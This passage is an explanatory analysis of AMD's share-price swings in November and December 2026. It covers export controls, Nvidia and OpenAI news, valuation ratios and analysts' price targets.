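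Investors changed their minds on 13 November, when AMD closed 8.45 percent lower, at $535.83, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026). MarketWatch's *AMD and other chip stocks slide* (2026) attributes the fall to Nvidia's financing of much of the AI industry, because greater caution at Nvidia could reduce spending on every company's chips. The German article *Exportangst* (2026) attributes it to the threat of tighter US controls on chip exports to China. Both explanations are plausible, and one day's share prices can't show which mattered more.

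AMD fell almost 8 percent on 19 November, losing about $67 billion of market value. *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling* (Phillips, 2026) lists several causes, including a short seller's report on AMD's exposure to China and investors selling chip shares to buy Anthropic's. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so their reports need independent confirmation.

On 24 November, AMD's share price fell another 8.86 percent after the US government barred Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and a Singapore unit of Alibaba from buying advanced AI chips. Shares in 30 of the 32 other chip companies worth at least $2 billion also fell, according to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles 8% For A Second Straight Day* (2026). EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026) reports that AMD's shares reached their low for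 the month, $370.40, before closing at $418.68 on 27 November.

Chip stocks fell more than 10 percent in both October and November, the first time they had done so in two consecutive months since 2008, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. AMD's shares then climbed to about $490 on 3 December, a price calculated from EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026). That was almost exactly their price at the time of the results a month earlier. On 4 December they fell more than 8 percent.

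These share-price swings mostly followed news about politics, Nvidia, export rules and AI spending in general, and AMD did not change its forecast during any of them. They are therefore almost no help in judging whether AMD will reach $17 billion.

Investors already valued AMD at more than twice as much as Intel, although AMD had never had higher revenue, so AMD's value does not depend on passing Intel in revenue either. At $483.90 a share, AMD was worth about $790 billion. Intel's loss of $140 billion in market value on 30 October implies that it was worth about $350 billion afterward.

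### August, and why shares fall on good news

AMD's shares also fell after its second-quarter results on 4 August, even though its data center revenue had doubled from a year earlier. The August coverage that Wheatley links to attributes the fall to concern about rising capital spending. *AMD nach Zahlen* (2026), a German article for investors, calls the second-quarter results not particularly convincing. Yet AMD's revenue was at the upper end of its forecast range, and the company predicted a further 13 percent rise for the third quarter.

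A share price already reflects what investors expect, so if they expect revenue to double and it does, they have no new reason to pay more. They may also have hoped for more than the published consensus, particularly from a company that beats its own forecasts every quarter.

The share price also depends on how much investors will pay for each dollar of expected profit. Suppose they expect a company to earn $10 a share next year and pay 50 times that, or $500. After good results, they expect $10.50, but on the same day worries about AI spending make them willing to pay only 45 times earnings. The price falls to $472.50, even though they expect 5 percent more profit.

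AMD's shares fell 17 percent on 5 November, although its forecasts for the fourth quarter and for 2027 were each about 4 or 5 percent better than analysts had expected. Those forecasts could justify a price increase of about that size.

The November results got a better immediate reception than August's. One reason may be that AMD's share price had dropped by a quarter since early October, so investors were paying for less future growth. Another may be that AMD reported only five days after Intel's poor forecast, when many feared that AMD's would be weak too. By the close on 5 November, however, anyone who had bought AMD shares just before either set of good results would have been disappointed.

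### What analysts disagree about

Analysts who expect AMD's growth to last point mainly to its data center sales. Jake Behan of Direxion, which runs exchange-traded funds, told MarketWatch that AMD "gave the market a reason to stay with the trade" despite skepticism about AI spending. He took the report as evidence of continuing demand and "real" revenue. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said AMD's performance would encourage investors across the AI industry.

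Their argument is strongest about current demand, since customers bought $8.5 billion of data center products in the third quarter. But those sales don't show whether customers will earn enough from AI to keep buying, which the skeptics doubt.

Brokers rate shares and set price targets, which are estimates of what a share will be worth, usually in a year. Most of the targets Lincoln lists are well above AMD's price of about $450 on 4 December.

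| Broker | Rating | Price target | Above $450 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan | Neutral | $575, up from $550 | 28% |
| Truist | Buy | $605, up from $594 | 34% |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | Overweight | $700, unchanged | 56% |
| CLSA | Outperform | $710, set before the results | 58% |

JPMorgan raised its price target for AMD by 4.5 percent the day after the results, about as much as AMD's forecasts had exceeded expectations. It evidently saw the results as a modest improvement and kept its neutral rating, although 智通财经 reports that it expects additional AI spending to benefit suppliers of computing power and the rest of the chip industry.

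The main objection to AMD's shares is their high price relative to earnings. At the close on 24 November, they traded at 88.7 times the company's earnings over the past year, according to International Business Times. That figure uses GAAP profit, and the ratio was about 62 on AMD's non-GAAP measure.

Either ratio makes sense only if profits grow very quickly. If AMD's revenue reaches $94 billion in 2027, as its outlook implies, and its non-GAAP profit margin and number of shares stay the same, the 24 November share price would be about 30 times that year's earnings. If growth is much slower, the shares could fall a long way even if AMD's revenue stays ahead of Intel's.

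Lincoln reports that a contributor to the investment site Seeking Alpha downgraded AMD's shares for this reason after they fell on 5 November. The contributor also cited competition from Nvidia and Arm.

International Business Times warns that AMD's shares have fallen at least 35 percent from a record on six other occasions since 1980, and each time they lost another 41 to 95 percent before they stopped falling. Six cases are too few to predict from, and AMD was a much smaller company in all of them, but they do show that a large fall from a record doesn't make the shares cheap.

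智通财经 is more concerned about margins, cash flow and supply, because Helios racks could lower AMD's gross margin and are harder to deliver on time than single chips. It also warns against treating customer agreements as revenue. Late deliveries are the most important of these concerns this quarter.

AMD also depends on a few AI companies, including OpenAI, and its shares fell more than 8 percent on 4 December after bad news about OpenAI's revenue. Intel fell more than 7 percent that day and the semiconductor index 6.4 percent. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the fourth quarter, according to 梁 (2026), in *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售*. Nvidia had also disclosed serious weaknesses in its financial controls, so the news about OpenAI was probably not the only cause.

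Slower sales would make it harder for OpenAI to pay for the AMD accelerators it has agreed to deploy. Most of those deliveries are due after this quarter, so if OpenAI cuts back, AMD will probably lose more revenue in 2027 than in the weeks before 26 December.
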